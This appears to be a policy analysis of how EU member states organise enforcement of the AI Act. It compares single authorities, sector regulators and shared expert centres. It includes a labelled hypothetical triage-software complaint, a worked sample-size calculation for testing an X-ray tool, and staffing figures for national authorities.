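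Poland's system of individual opinions shows how a single authority can also be a single point of failure. For a fee of 150 zloty, about 35 euros, a company can ask the commission how the AI Act applies to its system, but it must include its own answer. The commission has 30 days to respond, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's answer becomes the official opinion. The commission can later correct a wrong opinion, but not if irreversible effects have occurred or could occur, and the company must not suffer for having relied on it in the meantime. An understaffed commission could therefore approve interpretations of the law that nobody there has examined, and Poland would have no other AI authority to notice.

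Capture is a related worry, because whoever gains influence over the only authority gains influence over all AI supervision. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026) records that 22 civil society groups asked parliament in September to publish the names of the candidates for chair and hold a public hearing. The hearing took place, but *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (Łozińska, 2026) reports that Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry, was the only candidate put forward by 11 September. Her background may well be an advantage, since the law requires the chair to have a strong record in AI. But the chair and the staff of the body that will supervise the government's own AI systems both come from the same ministry.

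A single authority looks easier to hold accountable, at least on paper. The chair of Poland's commission must report to the Sejm every year on inspections, opinions, decisions and lost court cases, so members of parliament have one document to read and one person to question. Critics of merged regulators, cited by interface, doubt that this is enough, because a body with many aims can excuse failure in one by pointing to success in another. In Poland, it could also be unclear who is responsible for a missed fault, because the commission makes the decisions, a ministry unit investigates and the sector regulator still enforces product law.

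### Sector regulators on the board

Supporters reply that a single authority can bring sector regulators into its own decisions. In Poland, the competition and consumer authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator each choose one member of the seven-member commission. The other three are the chair and two deputies. Decisions need a simple majority with at least five members present, so at a full meeting the regulators' four appointees can outvote the chair and deputies.

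The reply works for the sectors that have a seat on the commission. Wirtualnemedia.pl's *Była szefowa "Wiadomości" z KRRiT trafi do nowej państwowej komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that the broadcasting council unanimously chose Marzena Paczuska, a former head of the television news programme *Wiadomości*. Her experience should help with deepfakes, but it is less useful for judging medical devices such as infusion pumps. Krzypkowska wants the commission to tackle the labelling of deepfakes first, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). The authorities for medical devices, transport and workplaces have no seat, although devices and workplaces account for many of the high-risk systems in the Act. The chair may invite their representatives to a meeting, where they can speak but not vote.

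More seats would not fully solve the problem either. The four regulators' members are unpaid for this work, so they presumably do it alongside their main jobs. By the time a case reaches them, the ministry unit has usually decided what to inspect and which documents to request. Sector knowledge is most useful at that earlier stage. A device inspector on the investigating team would probably contribute more than the head of the device authority voting on the finished file.

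## The case for sector regulators backed by shared experts

A third arrangement leaves every case with the sector regulator but puts the AI specialists in one office that all regulators can call on. This office, known as a coordinating body, lends expertise and promotes a common reading of the law. Joint supervision is the broader term for any arrangement in which two or more authorities share information, staff, tests or investigations on the same AI system.

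This position holds that an AI system has to be judged together with the product it is part of, and that AI specialists are scarce. It takes one of these premises from each of the other two positions. The German government relied on both premises in its reply to the states, which the Bundestag printed, and called the result a hybrid.

For this to work, an inspector has to notice that a problem involves AI and ask the shared office for help. Someone there has to be free to answer in time, and an authority with legal powers then has to act on the answer. Four countries have designed such arrangements, which differ mainly in how much of this process depends on voluntary cooperation.

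### Germany's centre at the network agency

A German law that took effect on 29 July 2026 creates a "coordination and competence centre" at the federal network agency, the regulator for telecoms, energy, post and railways. Market surveillance authorities and the bodies that vet outside assessors can ask the centre for expertise on complex decisions. The centre can bring in other federal agencies or outside experts. It also works towards uniform answers to legal questions that come up in every sector.

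The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) explains how the final text differs from the March draft. The draft let the centre give technical support only when an authority asked. The final text also lets it offer training and test recommendations on its own initiative, though the recommendations are not binding. A new committee of federal and state authorities will discuss real test cases, but its conclusions will not be binding either. Machinery inspectors can use the centre too, although the EU has since moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope.

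The states got less than they wanted. The government had promised to examine their proposals on tax software and on treaties that would hand AI supervision to a federal authority, but neither is in the final law. The Bundesrat had also asked for twelve months to set up offices for AI used by state and local government. The law includes no transition period, so the states became responsible one day after it was published.

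German product authorities also have a wider task than their Dutch counterparts. The states wanted the network agency to enforce the Act's bans on certain AI practices in every sector, because product inspectors would need extra expertise to enforce them. The government refused, so that each company would deal with a single authority. A German toy inspectorate may therefore have to decide whether a talking doll illegally exploits children's trust, a question that the Dutch plan assigns to the data protection authority.

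Cybersecurity is the only area with common test rules. The network agency and the Federal Office for Information Security must write joint rules for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The security office fills this role until Germany names an authority under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It must also pass suspected breaches to the responsible authority, which must report back what it found. For training data, accuracy and human oversight, the law provides only for non-binding recommendations from the centre.

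### Looser arrangements in the Netherlands, Ireland and Britain

The Dutch cabinet wants two of its ten market surveillance authorities, the data protection authority (AP) and the digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), to share the coordinating role. The RDI has already chaired a working group of more than 20 regulators, which it said cooperated because none of them could supervise AI systems alone. The RDI also runs a laboratory for AI safety and security.

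In their first joint advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (2023) wrote that the market regulator concerned, rather than the coordinator, takes the lead whenever someone uses powers under the AI Act. The cabinet's letter to the Tweede Kamer adds a safeguard inside the AP, where AI supervision would be separate from privacy supervision and one board member would have to consent to decisions under the AI Act. The ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering planned to bring the bill to cabinet around the summer of 2026 and then to the Council of State.

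In the vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, the D66 parliamentary group asked whether the two coordinators could issue joint enforcement frameworks, interpretive guidelines or supervision agendas. The JA21 group asked what instruments they would have to enforce coordination. The cabinet's letter gives the aims but lists no such instruments.

Ireland named its fifteen competent authorities in September 2025. The think tank interface counted thirteen, presumably because it left out the two government ministers on the list. An AI Office of Ireland is to coordinate the authorities, act as the single point of contact and give them central access to technical expertise "as required". The government set 1 August 2026 as the office's opening date and published the outline of the necessary bill in February. The office would resemble the German centre, which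 is a unit inside a regulator with its own cases, but it would be a separate body.

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is a voluntary group of regulators, with no powers of its own and no central experts for others to consult. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded it in 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined in 2021. It has published research on auditing algorithms, and in 2024 it began a one-year pilot in which firms could get joint informal answers to questions that concerned more than one member. The regulators for medicines, vehicles and food are not members, so the forum mostly helps regulators that already deal with digital companies.

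| Country | Shared arrangement | Legal footing | What sector regulators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Centre at the federal network agency | Statute, in force since 29 July 2026 | Experts on request, training, test recommendations, a committee to discuss cases |
| Netherlands | AP and RDI together | Planned in a bill | Common reading of the Act, exchange of practice, help with joint investigations |
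| Ireland | AI Office of Ireland | Planned in a bill | Central access to technical experts, coordination |
| Britain | Forum of four regulators | Voluntary agreement | Joint research and advice, mainly for the members |

### Help from the EU level

The AI Act adds several tools for authorities that cannot manage alone, including joint investigations. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities and the European Commission can propose these for a category of high-risk AI systems that presents a serious risk in two or more member states, and the Commission's AI Office supports the coordination. Because the article is meant for cross-border problems, it does little for the more common case of a device inspectorate and a data protection authority in the same country looking at the same product.

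Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation kept under the Act when they need it for their own work. If the documents do not show whether someone's rights were breached, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. The Dutch list of such bodies includes the AP and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Commenting on the German draft, Hessen said it was unclear whether the federal government had named any. The final German law refers to these bodies several times but does not list them.

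Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing support facilities, which test AI systems at the request of authorities, develop test methods and give independent technical advice. These facilities could spare a small inspectorate from building its own laboratory for a few cases a year.

Article 68 sets up the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* lists it as one of three bodies that support the AI Office, along with the European AI Board and an advisory forum. The panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, but Article 69 also lets member states call on its experts for their own enforcement, though they may have to pay a fee. The German law expressly allows German authorities to do this.

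When a product runs on another company's general-purpose model, an authority may also get stuck because it cannot get the information it needs about that model. It can then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. The Act sets few other deadlines for help.

### A complaint about triage software

An invented case from Germany shows how this arrangement works. In September 2028 a city hospital installs new software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A woman whose heart attack has unusual symptoms is ranked low and waits four hours. A nurse tells her daughter that the software often ranks women too low, and the daughter complains.

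She can write to the network agency, which runs a central complaints office for the whole Act. The agency must forward her complaint to the responsible authority and tell her which one that is. If she writes to the wrong authority, it must send the complaint to the agency. She therefore doesn't need to know how Germany divides the work, but the agency does, and its decision about where to send the complaint is the first point at which the case can be delayed.

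If the software is a medical device, the state's device authority is responsible. If it is not, triage is still a high-risk use, and the network agency would handle a private hospital's case itself. But a city hospital probably counts as a public body, and the authority the state has named for that purpose supervises AI used by public bodies. Both rules seem to apply to device software in a city hospital, and the law does not specify which takes precedence. The two offices would have to settle it, with no deadline.

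If the device authority takes the case, it can demand technical documents and data from the manufacturer and inspect the software at the hospital or remotely, through a programming interface. It may hire outside technicians. It must involve the data protection authority if the case affects that authority's field, and the authorities concerned must tell each other what measures they intend to take. The law lets them exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary, so confidentiality is not a good reason to withhold a file.

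According to the manufacturer's file, the software ranks 94 per cent of patients correctly. The inspector knows how hospitals use such devices but is unsure whether the test data included enough women with heart attacks to reveal a problem. She asks the centre at the network agency, which should help, but the law sets no time limit for its answer and no order of priority for requests. She can also ask the EU's scientific panel, but she may have to pay.

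The complaint alleges discrimination, so the network agency also forwards it to the body responsible for equal treatment, if Germany has named one. That body reads the documents, finds them inconclusive and asks for a test. Under Article 77, the request goes to the device authority, which is already waiting for the centre's advice. The equality body cannot request the centre's help itself, because the law reserves that help for market surveillance authorities and the bodies that vet or accredit assessors.

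The test eventually shows that the software underrates women with heart attacks. The device authority orders the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. Under the German law, an appeal does not suspend such an order for AI in medical devices. No matching rule covers the network agency's orders on triage software that is not a device, so an appeal would normally suspend those orders unless the agency declared them immediately enforceable.

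Action against the hospital itself is harder. German authorities cannot fine public bodies for breaches of the AI Act. Before taking other measures, they must normally inform the office that oversees the hospital and let it comment, unless there is immediate danger.

If hospitals abroad use the software, the device authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. If the manufacturer fails to act and the authority restricts the software, other countries and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody objects in that time, the restriction counts as justified across the EU.

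In the Netherlands, such software could fall to both the AP and the health inspectorate, so the rule that the relevant market regulator takes the lead would not settle which of them should lead. The AP would also be one of the two coordinators asked to resolve the dispute, despite having a stake in it.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

The inspector in the example could ignore the centre's advice because, in the government's view, the constitution bars a federal agency from deciding for a state authority. The constitution would presumably allow a duty to give reasons for departing from the advice, but the law doesn't impose one. Two state authorities could ask the centre about the same software, get the same answer and reach opposite decisions, and neither would have to explain why.

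Publishing the experts' advice would put some pressure on them. When a public office asks the network agency whether a system the office uses counts as high-risk, the agency must publish the main points of its answer. It doesn't have to do so when it advises another supervisor, so companies and courts may never learn what the experts recommended.

A bigger weakness is that inspectors have to ask for individual support, and one without a basic understanding of AI may never do so. The new training courses and test recommendations should help.

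The complaints office could also help the network agency spot a defect in a model that several sectors share, because every market surveillance authority has to send the agency a copy of the complaints it receives in its field. The opposition Greens wanted to require complaints to be systematically analyzed for patterns and handled within set deadlines. The Bundestag committee rejected their motion, so the agency may look for patterns but does not have to.

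### When the experts are busy

Pooling experts reduces the shortage of specialists but does not end it. If a widely used model turns out to be faulty, every authority will need the centre's help at the same time.

The German centre's specialists could also end up working on the network agency's own cases first, because the centre is part of the agency. The agency supervises many high-risk uses itself, handles complaints, answers the Commission and has to run a regulatory sandbox, where firms develop or test AI under its guidance. The Greens asked for adequate staff from the start and a research budget for the centre, but the committee rejected that in the same vote.

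Delay can lead to approval by default. A company that wants to test a high-risk system under real conditions must submit its plan to the market surveillance authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. If a device authority spends a week trying to understand the plan and then waits four weeks for the centre, it will have approved a test on patients without examining it. Giving the centre a shorter deadline than the authority's would be an easy remedy, as would letting the authority pause its own deadline while the centre works.

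### When everyone is responsible

The Dutch PRO group asked the cabinet how it would prevent regulators from hesitating to act where their fields meet. The Dutch parliament's Digital Affairs committee also recorded questions from the Christian Democrats about gaps and overlaps, and from JA21 about who leads when powers overlap. These worries are reasonable, because regulators can easily meet a duty to cooperate without acting on the problem. In the triage case, each German authority could comply with every cooperation rule by informing the others and waiting for their observations while the software stayed in use.

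A sector regulator with sole responsibility can hesitate too, and under joint supervision at least one other authority has seen the file. But seeing the file does not oblige that authority to take over the case. A stronger rule would name a lead authority for each kind of overlap and transfer the case to another authority if the lead has not acted by a fixed date.

The German law has such a rule for one situation. The network agency can take enforcement measures against a federal tax authority only with the finance ministry's agreement. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, and if they still disagree by then, the case passes to the ministry. This avoids a deadlock, but it hands the decision to the ministry in charge of the tax authority under investigation. A rule that moved stalled cases to the more independent authority would serve patients and taxpayers better.

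### One test for all

The German states wanted to avoid much of this coordination. Under their "Einer prüft für Alle" ("one checks for all") proposal, federal and state authorities would recognise each other's tests and assessments instead of repeating them. The Bundesrat asked for the centre to develop the idea and examine what a binding version would require.

The government turned down the request. Its reply in the Bundestag paper repeated that the centre cannot bind state authorities, and added that the centre should not evaluate a structure it is part of. The government had not finished examining whether the states could transfer binding tests to one another, but said this depended mainly on the states' own organisational law. The final law does not mention the idea, but its wording leaves the states free to pursue it among themselves.

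EU law already contains half of the states' proposal. Under the general regulation on market surveillance, when an authority in one country finds a product non-compliant, authorities in other countries must presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise. No such presumption applies when a product passes. This difference makes sense because a manufacturer will contest a wrong failure, but a wrong pass may go unnoticed and, under the states' proposal, could clear a faulty system in all sixteen states at once.

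It would help if regulators shared measurements of AI systems but judged for themselves whether the results were acceptable. If one authority has measured how often triage software underrates the urgency of women's cases, others can reuse the figure as long as the software version is the same and the test data resemble their own patients. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on local conditions, such as whether a nurse reviews every ranking or only the urgent ones. Sharing measurements would save most of the specialists' time and leave the decision with the regulator who knows the hospital. It would also require a common format for test reports, which the centre could recommend under its existing powers.

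### Joint investigations so far

No authority appears to have completed a joint investigation under the AI Act. Article 74 provides for cross-border joint investigations only of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems start in December 2027, so there have been no cases to investigate. The Dutch plan only aims to make joint investigations possible.

Privacy regulators have completed joint investigations of AI companies under their own laws, in countries without a cross-sector AI law. In February 2021, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial authorities published joint findings that Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet for its facial recognition service, had broken federal and provincial privacy law. The company disputed this. The federal commissioner could not issue binding orders, but the three provincial authorities could,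 and did so in December 2021. The British and Australian privacy regulators also investigated Clearview together, then made separate decisions.

These cases show that authorities can gather evidence jointly and still decide separately, as the German and Dutch plans require. They also show that it helps to include at least one partner that can issue orders. But all the partners were privacy regulators with similar training and laws. A device inspector and a machine learning specialist have a harder time cooperating, because neither can easily check the other's work.

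According to the Social Democrats in the Bundestag committee, German authorities and companies did at least test the draft in a practical exercise, and the problems they found led to the new federal and state committee. The government must evaluate the whole structure within 18 months, by late January 2028, and again within three years. The first evaluation will come less than two months after the rules for high-risk uses begin and before those for AI in products, so it can examine staffing and procedures but hardly any cases like the triage complaint. The Bundestag also asked the network agency to develop indicators for the quality of its advice. The most useful would be how long authorities wait for the centre's advice and how often they follow it.

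## How much technical skill supervision takes

The three positions differ partly because their defenders have different work in mind. Defenders of sector regulators picture an inspector who judges a product and needs some additional knowledge of AI. Defenders of a central authority picture an engineer who examines a model's inner workings, and such engineers are scarce. A single case can involve both kinds of work at different stages. The table shows the stages of one case, from the first report to the final order.

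| Task | Legal basis in the AI Act | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | Article 73 (incident reports), Article 85 (complaints) | Sector knowledge |
| Decide whether the high-risk rules apply | Articles 6 and 80 | Sector knowledge, some AI knowledge |
| Read the technical file | Article 74(12) | Sector knowledge, statistics |
| Request data or source code | Article 74(12) and (13) | Statistics for data, machine learning for code |
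| Test the system | Articles 74 and 79 | Statistics |
| Judge the cause | Article 79 | Machine learning, sector knowledge |
| Order a correction | Article 79 | Sector knowledge; machine learning to judge the repair |

### What an inspector can do before testing

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The provider then investigates its own system, and must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later inquiry. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. A week is too short to evaluate an imaging model properly, so the first decision depends on knowing the sector, for example whether hospitals could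 manage without the product for a month.

The authority also has to recognise when a case involves AI. Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Reports of deaths and injuries reach the inspectorate under medical device law, alongside reports of ordinary faults such as leaking pumps, so an inspector has to realise that software trained on data may have played a part. Most systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start are also exempt from reporting under the Act. For these, authorities depend on sector law and on complaints, which the European Commission calls an "essential contribution" to enforcement. The Act required guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI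 incidents*, 2025).

An authority deciding whether the high-risk rules apply first needs to know whether the product is an AI system and what purpose the provider intends it for. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with these two questions. In law, an AI system infers from its input how to produce its output. An infusion pump that learned its dosing rule from patient records would meet that definition, but one that follows a table of doses written by pharmacologists normally would not. An inspector who has taken a short course in AI can usually tell the two pumps apart by asking how the company arrived at the dosing rule.

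For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, a provider may declare that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. Under Article 80, an authority with good reason to doubt this evaluates the system's classification and can order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Suppose a company says that its hiring software only prepares applications and a recruiter makes the decision. Someone who knows recruitment will ask how far down the list recruiters read. If they stop after twenty names, the software has in effect rejected everyone below that point, and an inspector can establish this without examining the model.

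Doubtful declarations that a system is not high-risk have become harder to spot. The July Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed two items from the EU register of these systems: the provider's summary of its grounds and the list of countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they have less information to decide which providers to ask. The guidelines that Article 80 requires them to apply were still a draft, open for comment until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

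The authority first needs statistical skill when it reads the technical file. An inspector has to notice what is missing, such as the number of patients behind an accuracy figure or the hospitals they came from. Small companies may submit a simplified file, and the Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger ones, so more files will contain less detail.

If the file is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority full access, where its tasks require it, to the documentation and to the data that the provider used to train and test the system. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has first exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. Authorities would often learn little from the code anyway, because it mostly describes how a model was built and run. The model's behaviour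 comes from its weights, the numbers, often millions of them, that training has adjusted. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, but a general power in EU market surveillance law to demand access to embedded software probably covers them.

### Testing a claim of 90 per cent

Suppose a manufacturer states that its X-ray tool finds 90 per cent of cases of a lung disease, and doctors complain that it misses more than that. The authority wants to know whether the true rate has fallen to 85 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accusing a tool that does find 90 per cent, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching one that has fallen to 85. Since it cares only about a fall, the test is one-sided. The standard formula for the number of patients with the disease is:

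n = [z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the claimed rate, 0.90, and p₁ is the suspected rate, 0.85. The normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.645 for the 5 per cent risk and z₂ = 0.842 for the 80 per cent chance. The square roots measure how much results vary by luck from patient to patient.

n = [1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 252.2

The authority therefore needs 253 patients who have the disease. If the tool finds 219 or fewer, the authority can reject the company's claim. A tool that really finds 90 per cent would do that badly slightly less than one time in twenty.

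If 1 per cent of the people who get an X-ray have the disease, finding 253 cases means examining about 25,300 people. An authority can avoid this by using stored X-rays from patients with a confirmed diagnosis, because the detection rate is measured only on people who have the disease. The authority then has to check that the company didn't train the model on the same images, which is one reason access to the training data matters.

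A statistician with access to the data can do all this without knowing how the model works, but needs a clinician to help establish who really had the disease. Hospitals often do further tests only on patients the tool has flagged. Nobody then counts the cases it missed, so it appears to find them all. The clinician would also notice if most of the cases in the archive were advanced and easy to see. Because a tool that flags every X-ray finds 100 per cent of cases, the authority should count false alarms too.

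The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall to 80 per cent takes only 69 cases, but detecting a fall to 88 per cent takes nearly 1,500. Testing subgroups also means examining many people. If older women make up a tenth of patients with the disease, testing the tool on them to the original standard still takes 253 cases, which means examining roughly 253,000 people. A small authority could do the first test but would struggle with the last, even with a good statistician.

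### Where machine-learning skill is needed

The X-ray test can show that the tool misses too many cases, but not why. An authority can often act without knowing the reason. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and restricts or bans the system if the provider fails to act. Article 82 extends this to systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous, according to Simone Mohrs and Kai Zenner's overview of member states' duties on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For medical devices and other products, the sector's own procedure applies instead if it gives equivalent protection.

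Knowing the cause of a failure lets the authority choose a milder order and judge the repair. Suppose most of the missed cases come from two hospitals with new scanners. A statistician can find that pattern. The new images may be darker, or the model may have learned to rely on a mark that the old scanners printed in the corner. To find out which, a machine-learning specialist would change the brightness or blank out the corner and see how the results change. Darker images may need only a small correction, but a model that treats scanner marks as signs of disease may fail again at the next hospital, so the authority would want to stop its use more widely.

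Updates raise a similar problem. An engineer can read the list of changes to ordinary software, but retraining a model can shift all its weights at once, so an engineer can learn little about its behaviour from such a list. The authority can repeat the 253-case test, but the tool may find as many cases as before while missing different patients. A specialist can say which kinds of behaviour the new training data could have changed, and so what to test again. The authority also has to keep some test images secret, because a company that knows them can tune the model to them. What an update changed also matters legally, because a significant design change ends an older system's exemption from the high-risk rules.

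The X-ray test doesn't suit a general chatbot or an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses its own steps and carries them out. The test works because everyone agrees on what counts as finding a case. An agent that answers patients' questions, books appointments and edits records has no single task, so it can't be scored on a list of 253 cases. Someone has to decide which situations to try and what counts as a failure in each, and work out how the result depends on the wording of a request or the tools the agent can use. A hospital inspector knows which mistakes would hurt patients, but it takes people with experience of such models to design tests that bring out those mistakes and to judge what the results imply about situations nobody tried.

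The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises many of the best-known chatbots. A national authority that suspects that one of these chatbots violates the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. But if a software company builds a patient assistant on another firm's model, national authorities normally supervise it.

This division of tasks suits sector regulators that have a good statistician and access to shared specialists. Medicines regulators already judge the statistics of drug trials, so the X-ray test would be familiar work for them. The division would suit sector regulators less if agents became common in ordinary products, because the hardest kind of assessment would then come up in routine cases.

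### Handing the skilled work to others

Supporters of sector supervision can answer that regulators have long delegated technical work. A labour inspectorate doesn't test every lift, because a notified body assesses the design or the finished lift. AI supervision could work the same way, with private auditors and the EU's scientific panel handling the cases that never go to a notified body. Even the AI Office, which has more AI expertise than most national authorities, may appoint outside experts and auditors under the Omnibus, and may borrow investigators from member states if the national authorities agree.

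The law limits how far regulators can delegate the assessment of biometric systems for police, migration or asylum authorities. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority itself acts as the notified body, so it must have the skill to assess the system before anyone uses it, or hire people who do.

Elsewhere, the main difficulty is the assessor's relationship with the company. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, so a strict one may lose customers. The US aviation regulator left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. An authority that can't judge the assessors' work can't tell when they become too lenient.

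The Act makes states responsible for supervising notified bodies. According to Mohrs and Zenner, national authorities assess the bodies' applications, review their subcontractors' qualifications and can suspend or withdraw a designation. If they do, they must also work out the consequences for certificates the body has already issued. Article 31(11) similarly requires a notified body that uses outside parties to have enough competence of its own to evaluate their work.

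For an AI audit, this means being able to tell a good report from a weak one. Suppose an auditor tested the X-ray tool on 40 patients with the disease and found no significant departure from the claimed 90 per cent. At the same 5 per cent level, a test that small would catch a fall to 85 per cent only about one time in four, so the result is almost no evidence that the tool performs as claimed. The person reading the report at the authority has to recognise this, and also ask whether the auditor tested the version now on sale and whether the test images were new to the model. That person also has to know which patients matter most, which an auditor from outside the sector may not know. None of this requires the ability to build a model. As a further check, an authority could have a second laboratory repeat a few randomly chosen audits each year and compare the results.

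EU market surveillance law allows member states to let their authorities recover the costs of a case from a company that broke the rules, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office the same right. Neither rule covers the cost of outside experts who find nothing wrong, so an authority with a small budget may hesitate to order a test unless it already expects the product to fail.

### Whether the assessors are ready

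The best evidence on notified bodies comes from medical devices, and much of it comes from the bodies themselves. Their European association, Team-NB, warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). The shortage arose partly because some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

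The Omnibus postponed the rules for AI in products to August 2028, but Team-NB still thought designations and device assessments were unlikely to be finished in time. It expected bottlenecks, and it expected the late technical standards to make assessments more complex. If many existing notified bodies wait until the January 2028 deadline to apply for designation, national authorities will have about six months to process the applications before the rules start.

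Team-NB's members earn fees from assessments and benefit from quick designation, so its warnings are not neutral, and they don't establish how many bodies can assess AI. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026), which covers the group's annual survey, reports that staffing at medical device notified bodies has fallen because they have less work. These bodies may therefore have room to take on AI assessments, but reviewers experienced with conventional devices can't necessarily judge training data.

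Access to that data was disputed during the negotiations. BSI (2026), a British standards company whose group includes notified bodies, argued that outside assessors must be able to examine the training and test data of AI in regulated products, because otherwise they could miss problems in the data. The final Omnibus includes the provisions BSI wanted. Assessors can therefore ask for the evidence they need, and the limiting factor is their ability to interpret it.

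The authorities that approve notified bodies, the organisations that assess products, may be easier to staff with technical experts than the many authorities that inspect products. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, an analysis from just before the August 2025 deadline, found that draft national plans mostly centralised the approval of assessors but spread market surveillance across many authorities. A few specialists in one office could then vet every assessor in a country. Germany's March bill, however, gave the task to the authorities that already approve assessors under each product law. The assessors also want strong inspectorates. In July 2026 *KI-MIG*, a statement by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, called for Germany to build up capable market surveillance authorities quickly.

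There is less evidence on whether governments can audit AI themselves. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, commissioned by the British government soon after its 2021 AI strategy, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors. Many of the regulators were at an early stage with AI. Staff described gaps in knowledge and skills and difficulty hiring and keeping specialists, and they wanted a shared vocabulary for talking about AI. The institute recommended a common pool of experts run by an independent centre of excellence in AI, a description that the institute itself fits. The interviews support the case for shared expertise, but they are several years old and record what regulators thought they lacked. Giving the same regulators an audit report with a planted error, such as the 40-patient test, would show more directly whether they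 could supervise the people they rely on.

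## How many people and what skills the authorities have

A sector regulator could handle most stages of an AI case with its own inspectors, a good statistician and a machine-learning specialist on call. It is hard to find out whether authorities have these people because governments publish staff numbers for different dates, count different things, and often announce posts long before anyone fills them.

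The table separates people already at work from posts that a government or authority has calculated, budgeted or announced. Germany's numbers come from two parliamentary papers. *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, 2026) gives the government's answers to questions about the federal network agency's staff. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann et al., 2026) sets out for the Bundestag's budget committee what the AI bill would require after its final amendments. The think tank interface collected the Polish and Spanish numbers. The Dutch financial markets authority (AFM) estimated its own needs in *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). The EU and British numbers come from *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a Transformer news article from around September 2025.

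| Body | Posts that exist | Posts planned or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, federal network agency | 34.18 for the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together (January 2026) | 45, of which 35.2 for specialist tasks (June 2026) |
| Germany, Federal Office for Information Security | – | 13 (June 2026) |
| Germany, ZITiS, the IT office for the security authorities | – | 8 (June 2026) |
| Germany, federal institute for occupational safety | – | 5, from 2027 (June 2026) |
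| Poland, ministry unit serving the AI commission | – | 70 by 2027 (February 2026), down from 100 (September 2025) |
| Spain, AI supervisory agency (AESIA) | About 30 (mid-2025) | – |
| Netherlands, financial markets authority (AFM) | – | 4 in the 2025–2028 budget, more needed from 2027 (June 2026) |
| EU, AI Office | More than 125 (September 2025) | 35 more by the end of 2025 |
| UK, AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) | – |

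A dash means the figure is missing, not zero. The AFM is the only body in the table that supervises a single industry. The inspectorates for medical devices, toys and lifts will do most of the product supervision, yet their AI staff are the hardest to count. There seems to be no public figure for how many posts the Dutch food, health and transport inspectorates want.

Britain has put far more money into a central team than into its regulators' AI skills. The AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models but has no regulatory role, began with £100 million. In February 2024 the government promised regulators £10 million to build their AI skills. The Alan Turing Institute's interviews with regulators date from before ChatGPT and are now mainly useful as a historical record.

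Article 70(6) of the AI Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' resources, which ought to produce a full set of European figures. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025, but states had to name their authorities by the same day, and most missed that deadline, so they had little to report. The next are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for high-risk uses begin. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

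### Germany's 45 posts

The 45 posts would have to cover all the network agency's work under the AI Act, from carrying out its own inspections to providing experts whom product inspectorates can consult. They would also have to staff an independent chamber for AI used in policing, border control and the courts. Of the 45, 9.8 are for administrative support.

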